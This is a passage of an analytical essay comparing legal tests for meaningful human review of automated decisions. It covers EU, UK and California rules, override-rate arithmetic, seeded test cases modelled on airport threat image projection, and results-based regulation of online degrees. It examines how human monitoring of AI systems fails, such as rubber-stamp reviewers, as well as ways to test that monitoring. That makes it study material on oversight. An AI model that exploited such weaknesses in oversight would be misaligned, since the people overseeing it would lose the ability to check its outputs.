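All five require authority and some understanding. They differ more on what information the reviewer must have. A reviewer who sees only a score can reject it but has no basis for doing so. California addresses this most directly by requiring the reviewer to analyse other relevant information as well as the output. The UK draft refers to the data on which the decision was based, which may leave out anything the software never collected.

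Only the Dutch authority treats time as a separate matter, which is strange because time is the easiest of these conditions to measure. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a regulator can work that out from a staff rota. Under the other texts, the regulator would have to argue indirectly that nobody can consider the relevant data in 72 seconds. Regulators may have avoided setting a number because cases vary too much, which is also why the American negotiators rejected weekly contact. A minute is plenty of time to check a clocking-in record but far too little for a benefit-fraud file. Firms could still set and explain their own minimum for each type of case, but none of the texts clearly requires this.

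The records are also weak evidence of what reviewers do. An AI Act log can record that the system produced a score at 10:14 and, depending on the design, that someone accepted it at 10:15, but not whether that person considered the score before accepting it.

### A recruiter who reads the top fifty

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software scores their applications, and a recruiter opens the 50 with the highest scores, reads them carefully and invites ten people to interview. The other 950 get an automatic rejection. The recruiter is well trained, has the authority to hire anyone, and could open any of the 950 files.

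This hiring process has plenty of human involvement as a whole, but 950 of its 1,000 decisions about individual people have none. Most of the disagreement between the texts stems from whether they consider human involvement in the whole process or in each decision.

**The 2018 guidelines and the Dutch guidance.** Article 22 protects the individual, and nobody influenced the result for any of the 950, so their rejections are solely automated, however diligently the recruiter read the other files. They may still be lawful. The 2018 guidelines give a similar example in which a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and may need full automation to draw up a shortlist. With 1,000 applicants, necessity is harder to argue. The Dutch authority applies the same Article 22, so it should reach the same result. Its extra questions, such as whether the recruiter had time to disagree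 with the scores, matter more for the 50.

In the UK, the draft criteria apply to every decision about a person, so the 950 rejections are again solely automated. The ICO's recruitment report reached the same view about managers who merely glance at low scorers before rejecting them. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* insists on involvement for every candidate. The employer can still lawfully reject the 950 this way. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that software may turn them down before a recruiter sees their application, if the employer has a valid reason and safeguards are in place. The safeguards are much like those for police decisions, so the employer must explain the decision to the 950 and let them challenge it and ask for a human review.

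**California.** The second part of the test probably fails for the 950, because the recruiter reviewed nothing about them except their place in the ranking. Even if the employer argued that the ranked list is the output and that the recruiter reviewed it, the test also covers other relevant information, and an applicant's CV is plainly relevant to hiring. The rules on automated decisions would then apply to the 950, subject to the exceptions for hiring.

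Software that filters job applications is high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 will apply. The recruiter understands the system and can override any score, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use that power for each applicant. The arrangement could therefore satisfy Article 14 even though nobody opens the 950 files. The applicants would have to rely on the GDPR, which applies alongside the Act.

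The law firm DLA Piper, in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), regards reviewing every candidate as a high bar in practice. At five minutes each, the 950 files would take about 79 hours, and employers buy the software to avoid that work. The ICO's answer is that employers can either involve a human in every decision or automate openly and provide the safeguards. If one in twenty of the rejected applicants asked for a human review, the 48 files would take 16 hours at 20 minutes each.

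This choice is new in the UK. Until February 2026, an employer that admitted to making solely automated decisions needed one of a few narrow legal grounds, as EU employers still do. Now it mostly has to provide safeguards. That should make keeping a nominal reviewer less attractive, although paying someone to click through the list may still be cheaper than explaining 950 decisions and answering the complaints.

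### The case for describing the reviewer

The main argument for this approach is that it targets the reviewer's influence, which a list of required acts can miss. A reviewer can click "approve" on every file, but the clicks do not satisfy Article 22A or the California test if the reviewer had no power to decline or never looked at the information. The Cigna doctors' signatures would have failed both tests because the doctors did not open the files.

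This approach also works across services. A list of required acts written for teaching is no use for lending, and a list for lending soon goes out of date when lenders change their software. The ICO can apply the same five criteria to a pay algorithm and a letting platform. Firms can organise the review however they like, which matters when nobody yet knows the best way to check a new kind of system.

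Another advantage is that a regulator can check several of the conditions before anyone gets hurt. It can find out whether the reviewer's account has permission to change a result, whether the screen shows the original documents, and what happened to the last employee who overruled the system. A failed check is close to conclusive. If the software doesn't let the reviewer enter a different decision, the regulator can conclude, without studying any cases, that the reviewer's involvement is nominal.

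### Power that nobody uses

A positive answer proves much less, because a reviewer who can intervene may not do so. The Cigna doctors were qualified, had the authority to approve a claim, and could presumably have opened the patient's file.

This objection is strongest against Article 14, which is largely about what people are able to do. It applies only partly to the UK and California texts, because they also require the reviewer to consider the case. But a regulator that wants to verify that reviewers did "review and analyse" a case has the same difficulty as an inspector of online courses. Written reasons would not prove that they had, since a language model can supply those too.

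Firms' own accounts are not much help either. In survey figures cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking, and only 2% report no oversight. In a separate figure, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many call their systems "decision support", and infers that the 1% is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Its recruitment report, published the same month as the impact assessment, gives reason to doubt this. Most of the employers it spoke to described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that decisions were solely automated. These employers volunteered to take part and may not be typical, but they show how easily a firm can sincerely misjudge its own reviewers.

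The ICO's 2019 position answers the objection. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports the ICO as saying that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, and that firms should monitor what reviewers do. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, but a firm whose override rate is low because its system is accurate can still defend itself by showing that its reviewers genuinely assessed the output.

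The reply does not specify what would demonstrate a genuine assessment. The record that the 2026 draft recommends would help if it included the time spent, the documents opened and the reasons for agreeing, but the ICO specifies none of these. Its advice on monitoring is also one-sided. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the chapter on reviews that people request after an automated decision, tells organisations to analyse the outcomes and warns that frequent changes may point to a faulty system. It does not warn about reviewers who never change a decision.

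## The view that involvement must be proved by testing the reviewer

A regulator can also test what reviewers do, for instance by mixing cases with known errors into their ordinary files. Supporters of this approach think a provider should have to show such test results before it may rely on human oversight. A provider with trained, authorised reviewers but no test results would count as having no oversight.

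### Green's proposal

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, court rulings, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government software. None required anyone to check beforehand that people could do the overseeing. Green concluded from the experimental literature that people mostly can't, and that such rules can therefore do harm. They help an agency justify adopting faulty software, and when the software fails, they leave the blame with the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

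Green would presume that oversight is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise. An agency that wants to use software in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify using it at all. Green would ban some uses outright, and would give software a smaller role the more a decision depends on individual discretion. If staff and software are to share the decision, the agency would then have to test them together. Laypeople would first try the software in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap and shows where the collaboration fails. Practitioners such as judges or social workers would then try it. The agency could adopt the software only if the results suggested that people can oversee it and that decisions improve, and it would have to keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts,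 where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

Green wrote about governments, but the argument about who bears the burden of proof applies equally to an insurer or a college. The ICO put that burden on firms in 2019 but did not say what would satisfy it. Green asks for experimental evidence before the software affects anyone.

The view is strict because the reviewer's job is hard to do well. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it. Passing a test would not be enough either, because in Green's view a reviewer who reliably corrects an unjust system only makes it easier to defend.

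A checklist is a cheaper alternative to testing. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) drafted some items based on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, including whether anyone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI and whether the system has a stop button. A firm could tick both after showing its staff a short video. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers leave doubt. That seems sensible, provided that the people who fill in the checklist don't also decide whether there is doubt.

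### What a reviewer needs in order to catch errors

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer reduces risk only by meeting four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the system and the case to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it.
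- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose freely and keep paying attention. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be too dull for anyone to manage this.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to do the job properly.

Data-protection and AI laws mostly deal with a reviewer's power and knowledge. Attention and motivation are harder to inspect. A reviewer with a daily quota may have all the permissions needed and still mainly want to finish. An inspector can ask about quotas, but the best evidence that reviewers are paying attention is that they catch errors.

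Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an observer can fail by missing a real problem or by raising a false alarm. They also divide the job into steps, which helps explain why a reviewer failed a test. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it. If a loan officer misses a wrong score because the screen hides the applicant's payslips, more training won't help. Gaube and colleagues still list the evaluation of oversight among the field's open problems, so regulators have no standard test to adopt.

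### Five measures

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect because most systems already record it, but it is also easy to misread. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 400 wrong. The table compares four reviewers of those decisions.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 of 400 | 0 of 9,600 | 400 |
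| Perfect | 4% | 400 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 400 at random | 4% | about 16 (4%) | about 384 (4%) | about 768 |
| Careful but fallible | 4.9% | 300 (75%) | 192 (2%) | 292 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same override rate. Because only 4 percent of the outputs are wrong, 400 random overrides correct about 16 errors and turn about 384 correct decisions into errors. The other 384 original errors remain, so the total number of errors nearly doubles, from 400 to about 768. A regulator who set a minimum override rate would encourage random overrides, since an idle reviewer could meet it by changing a few outputs every day without reading them.

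The override rate is more useful as an upper limit on how many errors the reviewer caught. If other evidence indicates that 4 percent of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer overrides 0.1 percent of the outputs, the reviewer caught at most 10 of the 400 errors.

**The share of errors caught** measures what most people want from a reviewer, but it needs a partner. A reviewer who reversed every output would catch all 400 errors. **The share of correct outputs wrongly changed** exposes that reviewer, and it matters more than its small percentages suggest, because correct outputs are so numerous. The fallible reviewer in the table catches 300 errors, so wrongly changing more than 300 of the 9,600 correct outputs, or about 3.1 percent, would do more harm than good. If better software made only 100 errors, the same reviewer would catch 75 and could afford to spoil fewer than 0.8 percent of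 the correct outputs. Reviewers therefore have to become more precise as the software improves. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. An insurer that wrongly refuses urgent treatment does more damage than one that wrongly pays for a routine scan, and a real test should weight them accordingly.)

Time per case can prove that a reviewer neglected a case, as it did at Cigna, but it can't prove that the reviewer considered it carefully, because a file can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else. Even reviewers who are actively working may miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the code but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so asking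 them how sure they were wouldn't have shown how well they had reviewed the work.

**Agreement with a blind reviewer** requires a second qualified person to decide the same case without seeing the machine's answer. The comparison needs a baseline because competent people sometimes disagree. Suppose two blind reviewers reach the same decision in 85 percent of cases, while reviewers who see the machine's answer agree with it in 99 percent. Unless the cases differ, those reviewers are probably adopting the machine's answer most of the time. They might be right to do so if the machine decides better than they do, so low independence does not necessarily mean poor results. Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Two people who each refuse nine in ten applications at random will agree on about 82 percent of them.

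A provider can collect similar evidence on every case by making reviewers record a preliminary decision before the software shows its own. Green counts this among the more promising ways to improve oversight, but this extra step uses up most of the time the software was meant to save.

### Fake guns in real luggage

The share of errors a reviewer catches is hard to measure on live cases, because someone has to find the errors first. With a 4 percent error rate, a tester would have to recheck about 1,500 decisions to find 60 real errors. At 20 minutes per decision, that would take 500 hours. Seeded cases avoid this search because the tester already knows where the errors are.

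Airports have used fake threats to test baggage screeners for more than two decades. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which shows screeners fictional guns and other weapons and records their responses. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how a common version works. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to between 1 and 4 percent of passengers' bags as the screener looks at them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the fake image. Screeners who miss a fake also get a message, according to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat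 Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

The fakes also make screeners more alert. People are worse at spotting things that almost never occur, and most screeners will hardly ever see a real bomb. Reviewers of accurate software have the same difficulty because they rarely see an error, so seeding errors could improve their work as well as measure it.

Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, and those screeners must pass a test before they resume work.

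Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on fake threats predict how well they find real prohibited items. They compared scores from about 1.2 million fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But the screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that a screener would stop 90 percent of real threats.

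The airport data also lacked a usable measure of false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons other than weapons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections. A seeding programme for loans or medical claims would need to include cases where the tester knows the software is right.

The ICO's toolkit for auditing AI comes close to recommending seeded cases. *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. But the ICO lists these under "options to consider", below its expectations, which include a log of overrides with reasons and a manageable caseload for each reviewer.

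### How many seeded cases a test needs

If a reviewer catches 45 of 60 seeded errors, or 75 percent, the same reviewer might have caught 41 or 49 in another set of 60. This uncertainty is usually measured by the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share caught and n is the number of cases. Here it is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25/60, or about 5.6 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction. The Wilson method, a standard correction for small samples, gives an interval of about 63 to 84 percent. The reviewer might therefore miss only about one error in six, or more than one in three.

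Because n is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 63–84% |
| 240 | 180 | 69–80% |
| 960 | 720 | 72–78% |

If the law puts the burden of proof on the provider, the lower end of the interval matters most. A provider required to show a catch rate of at least 75 percent could not do so with 45 catches out of 60. By this method, the reviewer would need to catch at least 52.

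Ranking reviewers against each other takes even more cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which required an average of 214 fake threats per screener. A reliability of 0.9 required 481. Screeners at that airport saw about 345 fakes every six months, which implies nearly 12,000 bags at the airport's rate of 2.9 percent. Few loan officers or doctors get through 12,000 files in six months. If 2 percent of files are seeded, someone who reviews 50 a day sees one seeded case a day and needs about a year to reach 240. Someone who rushes through 400 a day needs six weeks. Precise scores are therefore easiest to collect for the reviewers who have the least time to think about each file.

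Pooling the test results of a firm's reviewers gives a quicker answer but can hide the people a regulator most wants to find. If nine reviewers each catch 50 of 60 planted errors and the tenth approves everything without reading it, the firm still catches 450 of 600, or 75 percent.

The tenth reviewer is easy to identify individually. A reviewer who catches 75 percent of errors would miss ten in a row about once in a million tries, and one who catches only 40 percent would do so about six times in a thousand. Ten well-made seeded cases are therefore enough to expose a reviewer who does nothing, if the reviewer can't tell which cases they are. The large samples are for measuring how good a working reviewer is.

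### Reviewers who recognise the test

Reviewers may be able to recognize the test items as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the fake images from their own airport. About a third looked wrong in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects in the bag, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of the fakes placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those in bags.

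Reusing test items can also make the results hard to interpret. Hit rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. A benefits office that reused the same invented claimants would soon have the same problem, and its staff would probably warn each other about them.

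Testers can make seeded cases harder to recognise by using real errors that came to light later, with the names and dates changed, and by replacing them often. They can also run occasional covert tests of a different kind and compare the results, as airports do. A large gap would suggest that reviewers are recognising the seeded cases. The provider shouldn't choose the cases, since it would gain from choosing easy ones. An accreditor or regulator could keep a confidential stock instead.

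This objection applies more strongly to laboratory tests, because the participants know they are being tested. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. The same criticism applies to the early stages of Green's proposal, which is a good reason to treat its monitoring after adoption as essential.

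### Cost, and cases that escape

Sixty seeded cases at 20 minutes each take 20 hours of a reviewer's time, about half a working week, and someone also has to write them. Langer and colleagues add that proper tests need people trained in psychology or similar fields, that results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that nobody has settled whether a firm should test again after each software update or change of staff. Small firms would find this hardest. One answer is to test more where the stakes are higher. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), applies the same principle to oversight generally, asking for more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people is high and accepting lighter ones elsewhere.

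A seeded case can also do harm if it gets into real use. An invented test result could end up in a patient's record, or a tester could alter a real applicant's score and forget to restore it. Airports reduce this risk by showing the fake only on the screen and having the screener look at the real bag again. Other providers could use invented people or closed cases, and have the system block every seeded decision before it leads to a payment or a letter. A provider that can't guarantee the block shouldn't run the test on live systems.

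### Work with no single right answer

Much of the work that laws assign to people has no answer as clear as whether a bag contains a gun. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses hiring software that selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men. The overseer can see the gap, but whether it is unfair is partly a matter of judgement, and the accepted answer may change over time. This makes it hard to show that an overseer who let the result stand was biased towards the machine. A therapist's reply or the mark on a history essay raises the same difficulty.

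Blind double review avoids some of the problems of testing reviewers with fake cases. The provider sends a random sample of real cases to a second professional, who sees neither the machine's answer nor the first reviewer's. The test then compares how much the two reviewers disagree with how much professionals normally do. It needs no answer key, and there are no fake cases that could be mistaken for real ones. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match is a partial precedent, but both may see the machine's match first, so their review isn't blind.

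For marking, a tester could also vary the machine's grade. The tester would take old essays whose marks no longer matter, show half of the instructors a machine grade of 55 and the other half a grade of 75 for the same essay, and compare the marks they give. The tester doesn't need to know the correct mark. If the two groups' marks are nearly 20 points apart, the instructors are copying the machine, but if the gap is only 2 or 3 points, their own reading decided most of the mark.

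When a person provides the service instead of checking a machine, the tester can pose as a user. GAO's *For-Profit Schools* (2011) describes how investigators applied to 15 for-profit colleges under false identities and enrolled in online classes at 12. They skipped classes or handed in wrong, irrelevant or plagiarised work. At six colleges the instructors followed their own policies, and some offered the student extra help. At two, instructors repeatedly noticed plagiarism but nobody removed the student. At the other four, at least one instructor ignored the grading standards. One undercover student submitted photographs of celebrities and politicians instead of essay answers and passed.

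Undercover tests work best on failures that no expert would dispute, such as accepting a photograph of a celebrity as an essay. They can't separate adequate teaching from excellent teaching. GAO also warned that one student's experience doesn't represent a college, and that colleges might have recognised the investigators and behaved better. Inside Higher Ed reported that the for-profit sector objected to being the only one examined, which is a fair reason to test public and non-profit colleges as well. Undercover patients in therapy would raise harder problems, because they would take appointments from people who need them.

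These tests cannot easily establish whether the reviewer or software caught an error. A reviewer could paste every file into a second AI system, copy its answers, and perhaps catch 58 of 60 seeded errors. A college that let software do its marking would probably reject the celebrity photographs today. Both would pass even though a person contributed almost nothing. That may not matter much if the law requires a human only because humans catch mistakes. But if the law requires one because providers owe students and applicants a person's attention, a high score does not show that they received it.

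## The view that results should replace the requirement

If the law requires a person only because people make a service better, a regulator could measure the service's quality and leave the staffing to the provider. A college would qualify for federal student aid if its students learned enough, or earned enough afterwards, whether professors or software had taught them. The college would gain nothing by listing an instructor who did no teaching, and inspectors would not have to determine whether a person or software wrote the comments on an essay.

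### The argument from competency-based education

In competency-based education, students advance at their own pace by passing assessments. The University of Maine at Presque Isle advertises its online programme of this kind in *Your Journey. YourPace* with the line "We measure progress, not time." The university's president, Raymond Rice, wrote to students in April 2026, in a letter titled *Washington Post article on accelerated degree programs*, that "the measure of your learning is what you can show".

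On this view, instructor contact is a cost, and counting it rewards colleges for spending money. An office manager who has run a payroll for ten years learns little from a weekly discussion of payroll, but a contact rule requires the college to offer something like it, and somebody has to pay for it. The rule also protects colleges that already spend heavily on instructors. A rival that taught equally well with half the instructor hours would risk losing its federal aid, so students might never be offered a lower price.

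The savings can be large. YourPace charges undergraduates $1,800 for an eight-week session in which they may take as many courses as they can finish, according to Wallack's Washington Post article *Students are speeding through their online degrees in weeks, alarming educators* (2026). One student earned a bachelor's and a master's degree for just over $4,000. More than 43 million Americans have started college without earning a degree, and many people with jobs and children can't attend classes at fixed times. Garn (2021), in *Report to the Faculty, Administration, Trustees, and Students*, an evaluation of YourPace for its accreditor, quotes a student who had been turned away by other colleges and completed most of a degree while recovering from a heart transplant.

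Wallack also interviewed a graduate of Western Governors University, the online college whose staffing federal auditors rejected in 2017. The graduate was in regular touch with a mentor but had little contact with her professors, so an inspector measuring contact with instructors would have found very little. Her employer promoted her after she finished. One satisfied graduate doesn't prove much about the other 194,000 students, but supporters of this view would say that a regulator should find out how they did.

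### The federal earnings test

Congress moved federal aid towards results in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025. The Education Department published the final rule for its earnings test on 1 July 2026, and the University of Michigan's *CAI Policy Insights* describes how the test works:

1. The Department finds the median earnings of a programme's graduates in the fourth tax year after they finish.
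2. It compares an undergraduate programme with working people aged 25 to 34 who have only a high-school diploma, and a graduate programme with those who have only a bachelor's degree.
3. A programme that falls short once must warn its students.
4. A programme that falls short in two of any three consecutive years loses access to federal Direct Loans, generally for at least two years.

The Department usually uses the benchmark for the college's home state. If fewer than half of the college's students live there, as at many large online colleges, it uses national figures instead. A college with many failing programmes may lose other federal aid too.

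The test is harder to cheat than the 1974 job-placement rule for veterans' courses, because the Department takes earnings data from federal records instead of relying on the schools' own counts. The Department also limits colleges' ability to close a failing programme and open a near-copy under another name.

The test doesn't depend on how a college teaches, and its thresholds are the same for online and classroom programmes. But Congress kept the interaction rule when it added the test, so an online programme whose graduates earn well above the benchmark can still lose aid because its instructors didn't interact with students.

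### The 2026 accreditation rule

Accreditors are moving the same way under federal pressure. In spring 2026 the Department convened a committee on Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization, whose negotiators reached consensus on 21 May. The Department proposed the rule in August and released the final version on 29 October with "no substantive changes" (Spitalniak, 2026, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Accreditors can opt in from 1 January (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Rule Adds Reviews of Campus Academic Freedom and Intellectual Diversity Policies*).

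Faegre Drinker's *Department of Education Proposes Sweeping Changes to Accreditation Regulations* (2026) describes the consensus draft. The Department kept most of its language. Under the draft, accreditors must judge colleges on completion, retention, employment, licensing results and relevant standardised tests, and must weigh graduates' earnings against the programme's cost. They may not impose a blanket ban on accelerated programmes that produce comparable outcomes.

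The draft has much less on instructors. It requires colleges to evaluate all of them regularly, whatever their employment status, and to protect their academic freedom. Neither Faegre Drinker's summary nor WCET's lists a change to the definition of regular and substantive interaction. The draft mainly rewrites the rules for recognising accreditors, and that definition is in another part of the regulations. The Department could not have abolished the requirement in any case, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

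The rule could still weaken the requirement indirectly, because so much of the requirement depends on accreditors' standards. The new rule makes it easier to start an accreditor, and under the draft a college no longer needs the Department's approval to switch. Henderson (2026) reports in *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* that public university systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states already plan to join a new accreditor backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Their reasons may have nothing to do with online teaching, but a college whose accreditor sets a demanding standard for instructors will have more accreditors to switch to.

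### YourPace

At Presque Isle, a college was selling a fast programme and an accreditor had to decide whether the results were real. The university started YourPace in 2017, with no set class meetings or weekly deadlines. Garn counted 340 students in spring 2021, and by April 2026 there were more than 3,000. The University of Maine System (2026) reported in January that Presque Isle, the smallest undergraduate university in Maine's public system six years before, was now the third-largest. That autumn it had 70 percent more students than a year earlier, according to the University of Maine System's *Maine’s public universities start fall semester advancing upward mobility of 28,000+ students*.

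Nearly 300 YourPace students earned a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024. Wallack reports that the vast majority took less than a year, and that more than a quarter finished all their courses in a single eight-week session. Those eight weeks did not cover four years of college, because students can transfer in up to three quarters of their credits, including credits from work experience and cheap online tutorials. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, quoted in The College Fix's *Fast-track online degree program at U. Maine draws accreditor’s scrutiny*, estimates that such degrees make up only a few thousand of the roughly two million bachelor's degrees awarded nationally each year.

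The pace is still hard to reconcile with the usual idea of a course. The student with the $4,000 degrees, a human resources executive, completed 11 courses in four weeks. Under the Department's traditional guideline, a three-credit course takes about 135 hours of work, so 11 would take 1,485 hours, but four weeks contain only 672, including nights. She must have known much of the material already, or the courses must require far less work than the guideline assumes. Supporters would welcome the first explanation, since the model is meant to let people skip what they know. The second would mean that the degree is worth less than it appears.

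The accreditor, the New England Commission of Higher Education, began asking questions after Wallack's article appeared. Its president, Larry Schall, had told Wallack that he had never heard of students finishing a bachelor's degree in a few months. YourPace was almost nine years old by then, the commission's evaluator had praised it in 2021, and the commission had approved its continuation in 2023, as the Bangor Daily News (2023) reported. An accreditor that judged colleges by results would at least need to know how long their degrees take.

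In October 2026 the commission told the university that it must get approval before adding competency-based programmes or locations. Existing programmes can continue, as Tomaselli (2026), in *Accrediting body decision won’t affect existing UMPI YourPace programs*, reported. The restriction resembles the arrangement of 2020, when the commission treated each new competency-based programme as a substantive change. According to Moody (2026), in *Amid Accreditor Scrutiny, Maine Officials Defend ‘YourPace’ Program*, the commission also plans site visits and has asked for four kinds of information:

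- the ratio of faculty to students
- how many credits students transfer in, and from where
- how fast students complete their degrees
- how the university verifies that students complete their coursework

None of them measures what a graduate knows. The first is a count of staff, which supporters of results want regulators to stop relying on. The commission probably had little choice, because the university could already show that its students passed its assessments, and the doubt was about what passing meant.

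Rice defends the programme by pointing to those assessments. Students must score "near excellent" or "excellent" on every line of the marking scheme, as the accreditor requires. Rice also told Moody that Maine has the oldest population in the country and needs people with credentials to replace those who retire. The university system says that the commission "affirmed the academic quality" of the programme, and that the programme has improved the earnings and employability of more than 12,500 adults. Schall was less positive, saying that the commission was "concerned about the practices" and wanted to know exactly what was happening.

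YourPace is an imperfect test of dropping the human requirement, because the interaction rule still applies to it. In October 2025 about 2,200 of the university's 2,939 students took online courses, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025). If those were correspondence courses, about 75 percent of the students would be correspondence students, and the university would lose federal aid for its campus students as well. In 2021 Garn found a good deal of contact between instructors and students. Instructors gave feedback on work in progress and met students on Zoom, and one student said that professors were easy to reach "all hours of the day". The student-faculty ratio would help show whether that contact survived a ninefold increase in enrolment.

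### Who writes the exam

A rule based on results is only as reliable as the measurement of those results, and in most college courses the college does the measuring. Garn reported that 87 percent of students who began a YourPace module completed it successfully, compared with 83 percent in the university's traditional courses. A regulator can't tell from the pass rates alone whether YourPace taught students better, its students were more experienced, or its assessments were easier.

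Correspondence schools profited when students gave up, whereas a flat-fee programme attracts students by letting them finish quickly. It therefore has an incentive to make its assessments easy to pass, which human teachers can do as readily as software.

AI adds a second problem. Rice oversees a philosophy course in which students write five five-page essays and one paper of up to ten pages, with no class meetings or group discussions. A language model can write all of that in minutes, so even if the marking is strict and the essays are excellent, the university would not know what the student had learned. In January 2026, Purdue Global, another online college, began requiring students in its accelerated programme to get permission before taking unlimited courses, citing concerns about academic integrity.

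Preston Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, told The College Fix that YourPace was "a pretty good way for folks to save money". But Cooper said it was critical that the assessments measure "real learning", and hoped that the state, the university and the accreditor were checking. The obvious check is for someone outside the university to write and supervise the exam. Nursing students already sit a licensing exam that their college didn't write, but history and business students generally have no equivalent.

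An accreditor could fill part of that gap with 50 hours of examining. According to the university's *Messages from the President*, 1,752 people completed degrees in 2025–26. The accreditor could pick 100 of them at random and question each for half an hour, under supervision, about work they had submitted. If 20 couldn't explain their own essays, the accreditor could be fairly confident that the true share among all the graduates was between 13 and 29 percent, which is precise enough to act on. A person would have to do the questioning, or at least make sure that the right student was answering unaided, so even this version of the view needs some human work, though far less than a rule that requires contact in every course.

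### Earnings and enrolment

Earnings have the advantage that the college doesn't mark them. But they depend heavily on who enrols, and the University of Michigan's digest warns that they may reflect differences between students as much as the quality of instruction. The Department does not adjust earnings for hours worked or most differences in local wages.

Suppose the earnings benchmark is $36,000. A business programme that enrols managers already earning $60,000 would pass even if it taught them nothing, as long as they still earned $60,000 four years later. A childcare programme would fail if it helped unemployed parents into jobs that pay $33,000. Colleges therefore have an incentive to recruit the managers. YourPace takes only students aged 20 or over and aims at working adults, so many of its programmes could probably pass regardless of teaching quality.

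Supporters can answer that a regulator should measure the gain by comparing graduates' earnings with what they earned before they enrolled. This would help the childcare programme and expose the business one. The comparison works better for adults with a wage history than for 18-year-olds. But it still doesn't separate what students learned from the value of the certificate. Rice told Wallack that YourPace students "literally just need a certificate" for a raise or a new job. If an employer reserves a promotion for people with degrees, the graduate's pay will rise even if the courses taught nothing.

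Another answer is that the federal test was only meant to catch the worst programmes. A programme whose typical graduate earns less than someone who never went to college should have to justify itself, whatever the reason for the low earnings. That is a reasonable use of the test, but many mediocre programmes still pass, including any that replaced their instructors with poor software and kept recruiting well-paid students.

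The delay in measuring earnings is a problem even if they serve only as a floor. If a college replaced its instructors with bad software now, the earnings of students who finish in May 2027 would be measured in about 2031. The Department needs a second failing year before it can withdraw loans, so it might not act until 2033. By then, a programme that starts six sessions a year, as YourPace does, would have started more than 30. Completion rates and supervised exams give earlier warning, and supporters can fairly say that audits of contact also look back at courses that have already ended. But an inspector who finds no teaching in a course can still act without waiting for its students' earnings to be measured.

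### Decisions about one person

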